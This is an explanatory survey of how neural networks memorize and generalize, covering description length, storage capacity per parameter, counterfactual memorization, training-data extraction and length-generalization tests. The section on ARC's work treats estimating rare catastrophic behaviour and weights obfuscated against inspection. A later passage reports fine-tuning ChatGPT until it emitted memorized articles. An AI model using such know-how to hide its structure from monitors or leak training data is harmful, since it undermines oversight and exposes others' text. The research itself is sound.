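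In a second experiment with rule 54, one model had to predict the final state in one go, while another could write out the intermediate states. With little computing power, the first model did better, and its epiplexity rose as computing power increased. Beyond a threshold, the second model gave a much shorter total description, and epiplexity fell abruptly. Finzi and colleagues think that the first model was learning more and more patterns and their interactions, while the second had found the short rule and was applying it repeatedly. They did not examine the networks' internals to check. If they are right, a network with higher epiplexity can be further from the general algorithm.

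In a chess experiment, models received the same games in two formats. In the first, they predicted the final board from the moves, which only requires following the moves. In the second, they predicted the moves from the final board, which requires working backwards. The second format gave higher epiplexity. After further training, models that started with it did about as well as the others on chess puzzles and were clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

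Finzi and colleagues also compared types of data and found that text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images, even though the images contained the most information in total. Over 99% of the information in the images was detail that the models could not predict, such as exact pixel values. They suggest that this helps explain why training on text transfers so widely. But they stress that epiplexity measures the amount of structure and not its relevance, so high epiplexity does not guarantee success on any particular out-of-distribution task.

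### AlphaZero and precomputed results

Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) discusses AlphaZero in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). AlphaZero learned chess and other board games by playing against itself, without any human games. In principle, a short program containing the rules of the games and the training method can reproduce every weight when run with the same random seed. The Kolmogorov complexity of the weights is therefore tiny compared with the megabytes they occupy.

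Those megabytes are precomputed results, since there was no outside data for them to record. Someone with the weights can play a good move at once, without first repeating the thousands of hours of computation on specialized chips that the short program would need. Finzi and colleagues mention an older measure of this stored computation, Charles Bennett's logical depth, which is the running time of a nearly shortest program for an object. AlphaZero's weights therefore have low complexity but great depth.

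Unlike a program to reproduce AlphaZero, a program to reproduce a language model would also need the training text or another source for the facts in the model. A language model's weights can hold both data and the results of long computation. The AlphaZero argument also doesn't show how AlphaZero's network uses its precomputed results. They could be evaluations of particular positions or general methods for evaluating any position, and the short program would specify the weights in either case.

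Winer suggests describing AlphaZero with a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. The first would be the short training program. Later ones would include more of the results and leave less to compute. Such a series would show how much time each piece of structure saves, whereas the shortest program alone hides all of that structure.

### Explanations as advice

ARC wants to use descriptions of this kind to predict how a network behaves, including how often it would do something catastrophic. Running the network on random inputs and counting catastrophes fails when they are very rare. *Competing with sampling* (ARC, 2025) gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a chance of one in a million. The chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so random testing would need about 10¹⁸ runs to observe a catastrophe. Someone who knows about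 the three conditions can estimate each chance separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

The planned estimator receives the weights and an explanation of their structure. Winer calls this explanation advice, a looser use of the word than in complexity theory, because the explanation depends on the particular network, which is the estimator's input. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the weights, that lets an estimator match the accuracy of random sampling in the same computing time. The estimator must also be "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined but which roughly means that it may not assume untested inputs behave like tested ones.

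Another of ARC's examples divides a network's behaviour in the same way as a two-part code. A Boolean circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, although a rough analysis predicts 50%. Only the first ten bits affect the output, and by chance slightly fewer than half of their 1,024 combinations give 1. The explanation should include the structural fact that only ten bits matter, but leave out the 49%, a random detail that the estimator can find by trying the 1,024 combinations.

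An explanation could just store the final estimate. To prevent this, ARC adds a second input, the context, and requires accurate estimates for randomly chosen contexts. A short explanation cannot list an estimate for every context, so it has to contain something that applies across them. Held-out examples test a network in much the same way.

The explanation must also be possible to find. Cryptographers have studied how to obfuscate a program, which means making it unreadable without changing what it does. Winer describes the result as a program from which no polynomial-time observer can learn anything beyond its inputs and outputs. The standard definition of indistinguishability obfuscation, the form that most cryptographers believe possible, guarantees only that nobody can efficiently tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs that have the same length and always give the same outputs.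 Even so, if one padded an adding program to the length of a table of sums and obfuscated both, no efficient inspection would reveal which one adds the numbers and which one looks up the answer.

This worst case does not show that ordinary training produces obfuscated weights, but ARC wants a method that can handle it. ARC therefore plans to run an explaining algorithm alongside training that records each piece of structure as it enters the weights. The algorithm would use at most a constant multiple of the training time. Anything the network learned, whether a scientific fact or a rule of thumb about Go, would also go into the advice.

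So far this is more a research plan than a method. Winer writes that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice. Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, is confident that good explanations exist, but in *Returning to ARC* (2026) he puts the chance that finding them is practical below 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers unnecessary.

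### Short descriptions and generalization

There is a simple mathematical reason to expect a short rule that fits the training data to work on new data. At most 2ᵏ predictors have a description of k bits or fewer, as *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) explains. Suppose a predictor is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs. Its chance of being right on n independent training examples is below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). The chance that any bad predictor of up to k bits fits them all is therefore below 2ᵏe^(−εn). To keep this below δ, it is enough to have

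`n ≥ (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε`

For the addition task, with 3,830 independent training pairs and δ = 1%, a 100-bit rule that fits them all is wrong on at most about 2% of pairs, with 99% confidence. A table of the training answers takes about 26,000 bits, and for that length the formula gives an uninformative error limit above 100%.

*Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (Chatterjee and Sudijono, 2026) applies this argument to neural networks. It defines a small programming language with loops, conditions and basic arithmetic, and shows how to turn any program in it into a network. The network's weights contain many repetitions, so they have a short description. If a program with L statements and V variables generates the data, and no variable exceeds B, then the shortest-description network that fits n independent examples has an expected error of order L³V² ln B / n.

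The main example is a program that checks whether a number is prime by multiplying pairs of numbers and comparing each product with the input. Given n random numbers between 1 and N, each labeled as prime or not, the shortest network that fits them has an error of order (ln N)/n. Only about one number in ln N is prime, so always answering "not prime" already gives an error of 1/ln N, or about 5% when N is a billion. The network has to do much better than that to have learned anything, so n must be well above (ln N)², which is about 430 for the same N. In practice n would have to be far larger, because the formula leaves out constants, including the cube of the program's length. The search for the shortest description finds this network without anyone designing it to detect primes.

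Chatterjee and Sudijono also allow a fraction ρ of the labels to be wrong. The network then has to store these exceptions, and its error on new inputs is of order ρ plus a term that shrinks as 1/n. Their theorem does not cover numbers larger than N, and they note that it does not cover generalization to longer inputs.

### Data that are not independent

In *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq (2025) drops the assumption that training and test inputs come from the same distribution. He starts with an idealized learner that gives equal probability to all programs of some fixed length and updates by Bayes' rule after each label. A program that needs C bits appears in many versions that differ in unused bits, and together these make up at least 2^(−C) of all the programs. If that program always gives the right label, the learner's total log loss is at most C bits, for any inputs in any order. If the program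 needs 100 bits, for example, the learner can give the right label a probability of one half or less at most 100 times.

Bushnaq then replaces programs with the weights of a network. C becomes −log₂ of the fraction of all allowed weight settings that compute nearly the same function as a good predictor. If one setting in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ does so, C is 1,000 bits, and each prediction adds a small tolerance. Covering new kinds of input requires these settings to match the predictor this closely on every possible input, not just on average over the training distribution.

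The bound does not restrict when the errors occur, so all of them could come just after the inputs change. Suppose two rules agree on every outdoor photograph of an animal and disagree on indoor ones. Bushnaq's learner may use the wrong rule on the first indoor photographs, but it receives the right label each time and soon stops using that rule. A network whose weights no longer change would keep making the same mistake. The bound therefore limits the errors made while learning under changing conditions, but does not guarantee that a finished network will work in new ones.

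### What the bounds assume about training

Chatterjee and Sudijono assume that training finds the shortest network that fits the data, and Bushnaq assumes exact Bayesian updating. Actual training is not designed to do either. It only adjusts the weights to reduce the error. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) likewise studies a learner that picks the simplest fitting program, and notes that this is computationally intractable in general. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) shows that suitable description-length objectives exist for transformers, but they are difficult to optimize. Some theorists use the overall size of the weights as a proxy for simplicity, and *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) derives a generalization bound from it.

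One can also measure the description length of a network produced by ordinary training. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies the prequential subtraction to the labels of the training set. It proves that, for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, the result is on average an upper bound on the description length of the weights, in a code suited to the training method. Memorized labels count in full, because the network could not predict them in advance and ended up certain of them. A network that stored 3,830 random answers modulo 113 would therefore score about 26,000 bits, while one that found the addition rule after 500 examples would score about 3,400 bits.

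In tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small labeled photographs, this score correlated above 0.9 with the gap between training and test performance. The test photographs resemble the training photographs, so the result provides little evidence about out-of-distribution inputs.

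## How much training data a network can store

Trained networks can have enough room to memorize their training data, so a lack of room doesn't explain why they do well on new data. An experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs in ten classes, with a random one. Standard image classifiers still learned to reproduce all the labels, with no change to the training settings. On new photographs they were wrong 90% of the time, the same as random guessing among ten classes.

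The labels take up little space. Each takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so the labels for all 50,000 training photographs take about 166,000 bits, and networks of this kind have many more weights than there are photographs. A network trained on the true labels has the same room to store a table of them, yet it does well on new photographs. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this puzzled statisticians. On the classical account, a learner generalizes if it can represent only simple functions, but such a learner would have failed to fit the random labels. Regularization, a family of techniques that discourage a network from fitting noise, does not solve the puzzle either. It could help in the 2016 experiments, but networks also generalized without it.

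Capacity therefore does not determine whether a network memorizes. It does limit how much, and later experiments have measured that limit.

### Bits per parameter

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small transformers on random strings, which have no patterns to learn and can only be memorized. Each string had 64 tokens, drawn at random from a set of 2,048, so writing it down takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Encoding it with the trained network's predictions takes fewer bits, and the difference is the amount the network has stored about that string.

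As the researchers added strings, the amount stored rose and then levelled off. A network with 6.86 million parameters stored at most about 25 million bits, the equivalent of 36,000 complete strings. Across sizes, the limit averaged 3.5 bits per parameter when each parameter had 16 bits of precision and 3.8 when each had 32, so the networks used almost none of the extra precision to store data.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, instead measured how much factual information networks can store. Like Zucchet and colleagues, they trained networks on invented biographies in varied wording. Each person's attributes take 47.6 bits to store, and the name takes a few more. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only how well a network predicted the names and attributes, not the rest of each sentence. Networks with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored at most about 2 bits per parameter.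 At that rate, a network needs about 260 million parameters to store the names and attributes of ten million people. Reaching this limit required presenting each fact 1,000 times during training. With 100 presentations, networks stored only 1 bit per parameter.

Allen-Zhu and Li calculated the figure of 2 bits per parameter from prediction errors and used quantization (rounding the weights) only as a further test. Morris and colleagues mistakenly describe the figure as an estimate from quantization. Rounding each weight to 8 bits after training barely reduced how much the network stored, while rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

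The two experiments differ in what they count and in how long the networks were trained. Every token of a random string counts towards the total. A network trained on biographies also has to learn English sentences and connect each fact to a name across many wordings, which uses weights but adds nothing to the total. Morris and colleagues also trained their networks for much longer. When the 6.86-million-parameter network was just full, they had trained it on each string more than 50,000 times.

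These differences may not be the whole explanation. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, presented each fact up to 40,000 times, as three tokens with no sentence around them, and still measured only slightly more than 2 bits per parameter. That suggests facts are harder to store than strings, perhaps because the network has to retrieve a fact from two tokens, while it can use a long run of preceding tokens to retrieve most tokens in a string. Nobody has tested this by training the same networks in the same way on both kinds of data.

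Two other experiments gave lower figures. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers built for modular arithmetic on random answers. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, used random 100-bit strings, some of which appeared far more often than others.

| Experiment | What the network had to store | Bits per parameter |
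|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings of 64 tokens | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, all of them without error | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | About 2 |
| Song and Ye | Random answers to arithmetic questions | 0.8 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random strings of 100 bits, unequally often | 0.5 to 1 |

Such measurements are lower bounds, because a better or longer training run might store more. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured storage in adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged. For several models, the measured storage on the largest set of strings was zero. The adapters had learned the overall statistics of the random tokens, but the training budget ran out before they had stored any single string to a measurable degree.

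Networks also store less from ordinary training text than from a clean list of facts. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful biographies with seven parts junk, and presented each useful fact 100 times, the network stored only a twentieth as much of the useful material as it did without the junk. Putting a special token in front of every useful text raised this to half as much. They compare the token to a web address at the top of a page, which a network can use to learn which sources are rich in facts.

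### The counting argument

Suppose a network's weights hold B bits in total, so they can take at most 2^B different settings. Suppose also that someone draws N answers at random, each from T possibilities. There are T^N possible lists of answers, and a network that gets every answer right needs a different setting of the weights for each list. This requires 2^B ≥ T^N, or

`N ≤ B / log₂ T`

The network can store at most B divided by the number of bits per answer, counted in answers. Allen-Zhu and Li extend the bound to networks that make mistakes by counting only the bits that the network's predictions save. They also point out that the bound holds only for randomly drawn lists, because a designer could build the answers to any one fixed list into the program that runs the network, which would then need no weights.

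If a network is right on more cases than its weights could store separately, the answers are not independent and the network is using something they have in common. Meta's language model Llama 3 8B has 8 billion weights of 16 bits each, so it can store at most 128 billion bits. At the measured rates of 2 to 3.6 bits per weight, the practical limit is 16 to 29 billion bits. There are 810 billion ordered pairs of six-digit numbers, and each sum takes about 20 bits to specify. Even with all 128 billion bits, a table in the weights could cover less than 1% of these sums, and at 3.6 bits per weight it could cover about 0.2%. High accuracy on a thousand randomly chosen sums would therefore show that the model is not using a table. It would not show that the model has a general algorithm, because a bag of heuristics also uses structure shared between cases.

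Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, so at 3.6 bits per parameter it has about 0.002 bits of storage per token. Even if each token took only one bit to encode, the text would be about 500 times too large to store.

The argument can also show where a network stores information. Basareh and colleagues found that the width a transformer needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts, but their network also stored information in its embedding table, which gives every person or thing its own list of trainable numbers. Their largest dataset had 49,920 facts of about 14 bits each, or 700,000 bits. The network's single layer had only 4,617 parameters, so storing everything there would take about 150 bits per parameter, far more than a weight can hold. The rest had to be in the table, which contained 99% of all the parameters. With the table included, the figure is about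 2 bits per parameter, so the slow growth in width is consistent with a fixed number of bits per parameter.

Basareh and colleagues also tested structured facts, such as symmetric relations, where "A is a sibling of B" implies the reverse. Networks needed less width for these than for the same number of random facts, so they were not storing each fact separately. But when the researchers tuned only the learning rate and batch size, structured facts needed as much width as random ones. They needed less width only once the researchers also tuned weight decay, which keeps the weights small, and the schedule for lowering the learning rate.

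If a network has room for the full table, counting parameters cannot show whether it looks up answers or computes them. Even at 0.8 bits per parameter, the network that learned addition modulo 113 could store its full table twice. Song and Ye found that the smallest networks to succeed at division modulo 113 had slightly fewer parameters than the estimated number needed to store the training answers. Because the estimate is a lower bound on capacity, this is only weak evidence against a table. The networks' correct answers to held-out questions are better evidence.

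Running out of room to memorize may lead a network to learn general patterns. Morris and colleagues trained networks on ordinary web text and measured how much better each one predicted its training passages than a larger reference model did. This advantage grew with the amount of text until the network reached its storage limit, and then shrank. Performance on new text worsened as the network approached that limit and improved beyond it. Morris and colleagues suggest that a full network has to share information between passages. Lack of room cannot be the only cause of generalization, because some of Song and Ye's small networks generalized immediately despite having ample room to memorize.

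The number of bits a network stores also does not measure how much of its competence depends on storage. About a hundred bits can hold either the modular addition rule, which is enough to answer 12,769 questions, or the attributes of two invented people, which are useful only for questions about those two. A network could use 99% of its capacity for facts and still do all its arithmetic with an algorithm in the remaining 1%.

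### Counterfactual memorization

To find out whether a network's success on a particular example depends on having stored it, researchers can train the network again without that example. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined the memorization of a training example x as

`mem(x) = accuracy on x after training with x − accuracy on x after training without x`

with both accuracies averaged over many training runs. A score near 1 means that the network gets the example right only if it was in the training data. A score near 0 can mean that the other examples were enough to predict it, or that the network failed on it either way. Averaged over the training set, the score equals the expected gap between accuracy on training data and accuracy on new data.

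Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, trained a few thousand networks on random subsets of the training data. Each example was in some subsets and missing from others, so the same networks could be used to score every example for memorization. Retraining separately for each example would take millions of runs on a dataset of 50,000.

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues applied this to text in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021). For each of three datasets, they trained 400 language models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents, and measured the share of each document's tokens that a model predicted correctly. On news articles, accuracy was 47.6% for training documents and 31.1% for new ones. The average memorization score, which is the difference between the two, was about 0.17. Documents in unusual formats scored highest,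 including a report entirely in capital letters at 0.65. News reports of specific events often came next, with one at 0.28. Automatically generated articles about stock options, which differ only in the company name and a few numbers, scored about 0.04.

The low score for generated articles shows that counterfactual memorization is different from recitation. If a text has a hundred near-copies in the training data, removing one changes almost nothing, even if the model can recite the text perfectly. Measuring counterfactual memorization also takes a lot of compute for large models, and *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) proposes an alternative that takes less.

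### Feldman's long-tail argument

Feldman argued that the most accurate learner often has to memorize single odd examples, even though this looks like a waste of capacity. He models each class as a mixture of many subpopulations. Images of birds, for instance, include different species, seen close up, in foliage or in flight. A few subpopulations are common and very many are rare, a pattern statisticians call a long tail. A learner can do little better than guess on a subpopulation until it has been trained on an example from it.

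In a dataset of n examples, some subpopulations appear exactly once. Storing the label of such an example improves accuracy on every later member of its subpopulation if that subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all data, but gains nothing if the example is an outlier that will never recur. With only one example, the learner can't tell which case applies, so it has to store both kinds or lose the benefit of the useful ones. This holds even if a few of the labels are wrong.

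Feldman considers a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, where the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only example from their subpopulation. With ten classes, the best possible learner has an error rate of about 15%. A learner that does not store these single examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

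Feldman has to assume that a network also uses a stored answer for similar inputs, unlike a lookup table. He calls this coupling, proves that it holds for some simpler learners, and considers it likely for deep networks. Such a network does better on new data but has no rule that covers the whole class.

Feldman and Zhang looked for this effect in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. About 32% of the training examples had memorization scores of at least 0.3. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a random set of the same size. They also found 1,641 pairs in which a memorized training photograph substantially raised accuracy on a particular test photograph. The two photographs were clearly alike in most pairs. Of the 1,462 test photographs involved, 1,298 depended on only one training photograph to this degree, as the theory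 predicts. However, the 1,462 photographs were less than 3% of the test set, and networks trained without any of the highly memorized examples kept most of their accuracy.

Feldman also points to training with a privacy guarantee, which limits how much a network can depend on any one example. In one comparison, it lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. These losses fit his theory, but private training also restricts learning in other ways.

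Earlier work by Devansh Arpit and others concluded that learning does not need memorization, because regularization made networks worse at fitting random labels with little effect on test accuracy. Feldman and Zhang reply that these networks still memorized many of the random labels and fitted the true training data almost perfectly. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how far the proofs apply to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends Feldman's argument, suggesting that memorized rare cases can also help with new combinations of their features.

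### Recitation of training text

A language model can store only a tiny fraction of its training text, but it can still reproduce a great deal. At three bits per token, a 100,000-token book needs 300,000 bits, about a millionth of the capacity of a 70-billion-parameter model at 3.6 bits per parameter. In tests by Cooper and colleagues, the largest Llama 3 models appeared to have memorized most of several books, and some in full. Models from Meta, Alibaba and Google DeepMind had often memorized the same passages, probably because other documents quote them repeatedly.

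Repetition helps explain why these results are compatible with those of Morris and colleagues, who removed all duplicates from their text. With enough training text, their networks completed training passages no more often than unseen ones, so general prediction could account for every successful extraction. But a network can sometimes store a string without repetition. Nguyen and colleagues trained networks on random strings and then replaced all the strings with new ones. The networks stored the second set much faster than the first, and the largest one-layer network stored some new strings after a single presentation. Nguyen and colleagues call this meta-memorization. Training on strings with no pattern can therefore still improve a network's general ability to store strings.

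Tests that require an exact match can miss stored text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) also counted continuations within five edits of the original. For one passage, the estimated probability of an exact continuation was zero, while near-exact ones had a total probability of 86%. Models trained as chatbots tend not to recite a text when given its opening, but may still store it. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes an experiment in which further training ChatGPT through its public interface made it output pieces of *New York Times* articles it had memorized earlier.

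Models also reproduce material from alignment training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions, behave safely and reason. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, studied OLMo 2 13B, whose training data is public. Given only the markers that open a user's turn, the model generated a user's question and an answer. They repeated this a million times and searched 939,000 training examples for the closest match in meaning to each output. They found at least ten times as much memorized material this way as by comparing characters. For example, one generated multiple-choice question had the same problem, answer and explanation as a training example but different wrong options.

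A match in meaning is weaker evidence of storage than a match in wording, because a model that had only learned what such questions are like might also produce something close to one of 939,000 examples. But some matches were exact, including ones from reinforcement learning, which reinforces a model's successful attempts to solve problems. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained this way, reproduced a question about dividing polynomials word for word. Reinforcement learning raised the probability of the model generating some training questions from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. Barbero and colleagues found this surprising, since the method rewards good answers and not the repetition of questions.

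After reciting the polynomial question, the model wrote out a long division and gave the correct answer. The training data for this stage contained only questions and final answers, so the model could not have copied the steps from it. The model could still have remembered the answer, and the recitation alone does not show whether it needed the steps.

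## Tests that change the problem

Many tests keep the rule that determines the answer and change what a network could have memorized, such as the number base, the names and numbers in a question, or the length of the input. For example, changing a coefficient in the polynomial question that Barbero and colleagues' model recited would help show whether the model had remembered the answer, because a remembered answer would be wrong but long division would still work.

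A network that stays accurate when the problem is changed does not depend on stored answers to the original questions. It may still have stored answers to the new ones if its training data included them. A drop in accuracy may mean that the network had memorized the original answers, but the new questions may also be harder or in a format the network handles poorly.

### Arithmetic in another base

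Base 8 has no digits 8 or 9, so the number after 7 is written 10. Addition follows the procedure taught in school, except that a column carries at eight instead of ten. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) uses 14 + 57 in base 8 as an example. The right column adds up to eleven, which is one eight and three, so one writes 3 and carries 1. The left column gives 1 + 1 + 5 = 7, so the answer is 73. A model that recalls the sum from ordinary arithmetic will answer 71.

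*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested GPT-4 and other models on two-digit sums in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16, and on ten other familiar tasks with a changed convention. The models were substantially less accurate than on the usual versions, but still got a fair number right. The paper concluded that the models had some general skill at these tasks but often relied on narrow procedures that did not transfer.

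The study also asked the models to count in each base, to check whether they were using the right one. In base 8, 20 follows 17. If a model answers 18, it isn't working in base 8, so its wrong sums are weak evidence about whether it can add. Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing while 9 and 11 are rare, so comparing accuracy across them shows how much it depends on practice with a particular base.

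A model that ignores the base and adds in base 10 will still get some base-8 sums right. For example, 14 + 32 is 46 in both bases because neither column reaches eight. The answers match for 756 of the 3,136 possible sums of two-digit numbers, or 24%, so a score of 24% on randomly chosen sums would be no evidence of skill in base 8.

A perfect score would not rule out a lookup table either. The four bases have about 78,000 two-digit sums in total, and the answers take less than 700,000 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, 350,000 parameters could hold them all. A model's training text is unlikely to contain every one of these sums, but the test cannot confirm that.

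### New names and numbers

Suppose a word problem says that Maria has 31 red marbles and 48 blue ones, and that a new bag brings her total to 240. The bag contains 161 marbles. A template replaces the name and the three numbers with blanks and gives the answer as total − red − blue. If the two counts range from 5 to 99 and the total from 200 to 500, one template produces 2.7 million versions for each name.

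*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school word problems, into templates for generating new versions. Models' scores varied noticeably between versions of the same problems, and all the models did worse when only the numbers changed. The drop was small for the strongest models and larger for several small ones.

If a model still solves a problem after the numbers change, it isn't recalling a stored answer, but it could be using a stored formula. A model that had learned to subtract both counts from the total whenever this wording appeared would solve all 2.7 million versions. The study therefore also removed a clause from some problems and added one or two to others, which changes the formula. Accuracy fell as the number of clauses rose, but that alone is weak evidence of memorization, because problems with more steps are harder for anyone.

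In another variant, the researchers added a sentence that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer, such as a remark that a certain number of the fruit in a problem were smaller than average. This lowered accuracy by up to 65%. Models often used the extra number in the calculation, which suggests that they were matching the problem to a familiar type. But nearly every number in a school problem matters, so some models may have treated this one as relevant too.

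A small change in the wording of a logic puzzle can reverse its answer. Suppose A and B each either always tell the truth or always lie. A says, "B is a liar." B says, "We both tell the truth." B's statement cannot be true, because then A would also be telling the truth in calling B a liar. So B lies and A tells the truth. If B instead says, "Exactly one of us tells the truth," then B tells the truth and A lies. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, fine-tuned models on puzzles of this type. The models learned to solve nearly all the training puzzles but often failed on slightly altered ones. The same training also made them better at puzzles they had never seen, so they were learning to reason as well as memorizing.

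Published templates become less useful over time because later models may have trained on thousands of versions of them. *LPDS* (2026) reuses the 100 templates from *GSM-Symbolic* with longer lists of names and objects, and makes the problems harder while keeping their logic. The questions are new, but a model could still have stored the 100 formulas.

### Longer inputs

A transformer uses the same weights for inputs of every length, just as a uniform machine uses the same program. Success at every length is therefore the practical counterpart of a uniform algorithm. A network that had learned a separate method for each length in its training data would fail at the next length. No experiment can test every length, but as numbers get longer, there are soon far too many possible sums to store in a table.

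Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, trained transformers to count. Given 2 and 5, for example, the network had to output 2, 3, 4, 5 and then stop. The training sequences had up to 50 numbers, with start and end points between 0 and 155. The network then counted almost perfectly through sequences of 100. It could do this by running a short program that outputs the first number, keeps adding 1 to the latest output, and stops at the last number. Zhou and colleagues found some evidence of this program inside the networks. For the step that adds 1, however, the network could have memorized which number follows each number up to 155, so it might extend to longer sequences but not to larger numbers.

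When all the training sequences had the same length, the networks did not generalize to other lengths at all. A network trained that way can fit its data with a rule that works only at that length.

A model can also fail on long inputs because of how the test is set up. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then treated these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An experimenter who tests long problems with a short output limit can make the same mistake.

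### Which tasks transformers extend

Zhou and colleagues proposed a way to predict which tasks transformers will extend to longer inputs. It uses RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP, which is a programming language designed to describe what a transformer can compute. Each line of a RASP-L program corresponds to at most one transformer layer, and programs cannot contain loops because the number of layers is fixed. A program may compare two positions in the text or move to the next or previous one, but it may not do other arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input. Such arithmetic could require different weights for each length.

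*What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?* conjectures that a transformer is likely to extend to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and no shorter program fits the training data. This is a version of the minimum description length principle that measures program length in a language designed to match what transformers compute. The conjecture is meant to predict behaviour, and the paper does not claim that the weights contain the program.

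| Task | Simple RASP-L program? | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | Yes | Nearly perfect at twice the training length |
| Find the most common of 52 symbols | Yes | Median accuracy of 50% at length 60, after training up to length 10 |
| Copy a list without repeats | Yes | Perfect at length 50, after training up to length 40 |
| Sort a list | Yes | Strong at length 50, after training up to length 35 |
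| Copy a list of two repeating symbols | No | Fails |
| Add two numbers | No | No better than chance with five extra tokens |
| Tell whether the number of ones is odd | No | No better than chance with five extra tokens |

In a copying task, a small difference in the input can change what the network has to do. If no symbol repeats, the network can search the original list for the symbol it just wrote and write the one that follows. With repeated symbols, it has to keep track of its exact position.

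Addition is difficult because the network has to find the matching digits in the two numbers and write the leftmost digit first, even though carries start from the right. Zhou and colleagues marked each digit's place with a letter and reversed the answer, so 54 + 37 = 91 became `a5 b4 + a3 b7 > b1 a9`. Each new digit then depends only on one column and the digit just written. Most networks trained this way on sums of more than 40 digits were perfect on 50-digit sums, even when a carry ran through the entire number, as in 381 + 619.

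With the letters and the usual digit order, networks extended to random sums but failed on sums with long carries. Random sums rarely contain long carries, because a carry passes through a column only if the two digits add up to 9, which happens one time in ten. A network that uses only the six columns to the right is therefore wrong about at most one digit in a million, so training does very little to correct it. When training included many long carries, networks learned to extend in the usual order too.

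Written-out steps can make up for the lack of loops. In a test of whether a string contained an odd number of 1s, the network wrote a plus or minus after each 1 to record whether the count so far was even or odd. Most networks trained on strings of more than 35 symbols then succeeded at length 50. But when the task was to find the most common symbol, written steps made the results worse because they required a more complicated program. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) builds a loop into the network instead, by running the same layers more times on harder problems. On longer inputs, this worked better than the methods it was compared with, including on addition.

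Most of these extensions are modest. Going from 40 digits to 50 rules out a table of sums but does not show that the network would be right at 500. Zhou and colleagues did not expect perfect accuracy at every length, in part because networks compute with limited precision.

The RASP-L test relies on someone finding a short program, so failing to find one does not prove that none exists. C-RASP (Counting RASP) makes it possible to prove that no program exists for a task. Its programs can count the earlier positions that meet a condition, and add and compare these counts. For example, a program can check that brackets balance by confirming that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and that the totals are equal at the end. No C-RASP program can tell whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, because that depends on the remainder when the count is divided by two.

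*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves that, under an idealized model of training, transformers generalize to longer inputs on every task that C-RASP can express. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains that this idealized training produces a sequence of transformers, each trained on longer inputs than the last, that eventually all use the same algorithm. Ordinary training produces a single network from inputs of limited length, so the guarantee does not apply to it directly.

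Transformers can represent many tasks outside C-RASP, but only with more layers or larger weights as the input grows, according to *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025). If training favours simpler solutions, it will produce one that works only up to the lengths in the training data. This resembles a non-uniform family, with a different network for each range of lengths.

Experiments support the prediction. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) trained transformers to recognize regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with fixed memory can recognize. The training strings had up to 200 symbols and the test strings up to 500. Whatever random weights they started from, the transformers stayed accurate on languages within C-RASP, while their accuracy on the others fell steadily as the strings got longer.

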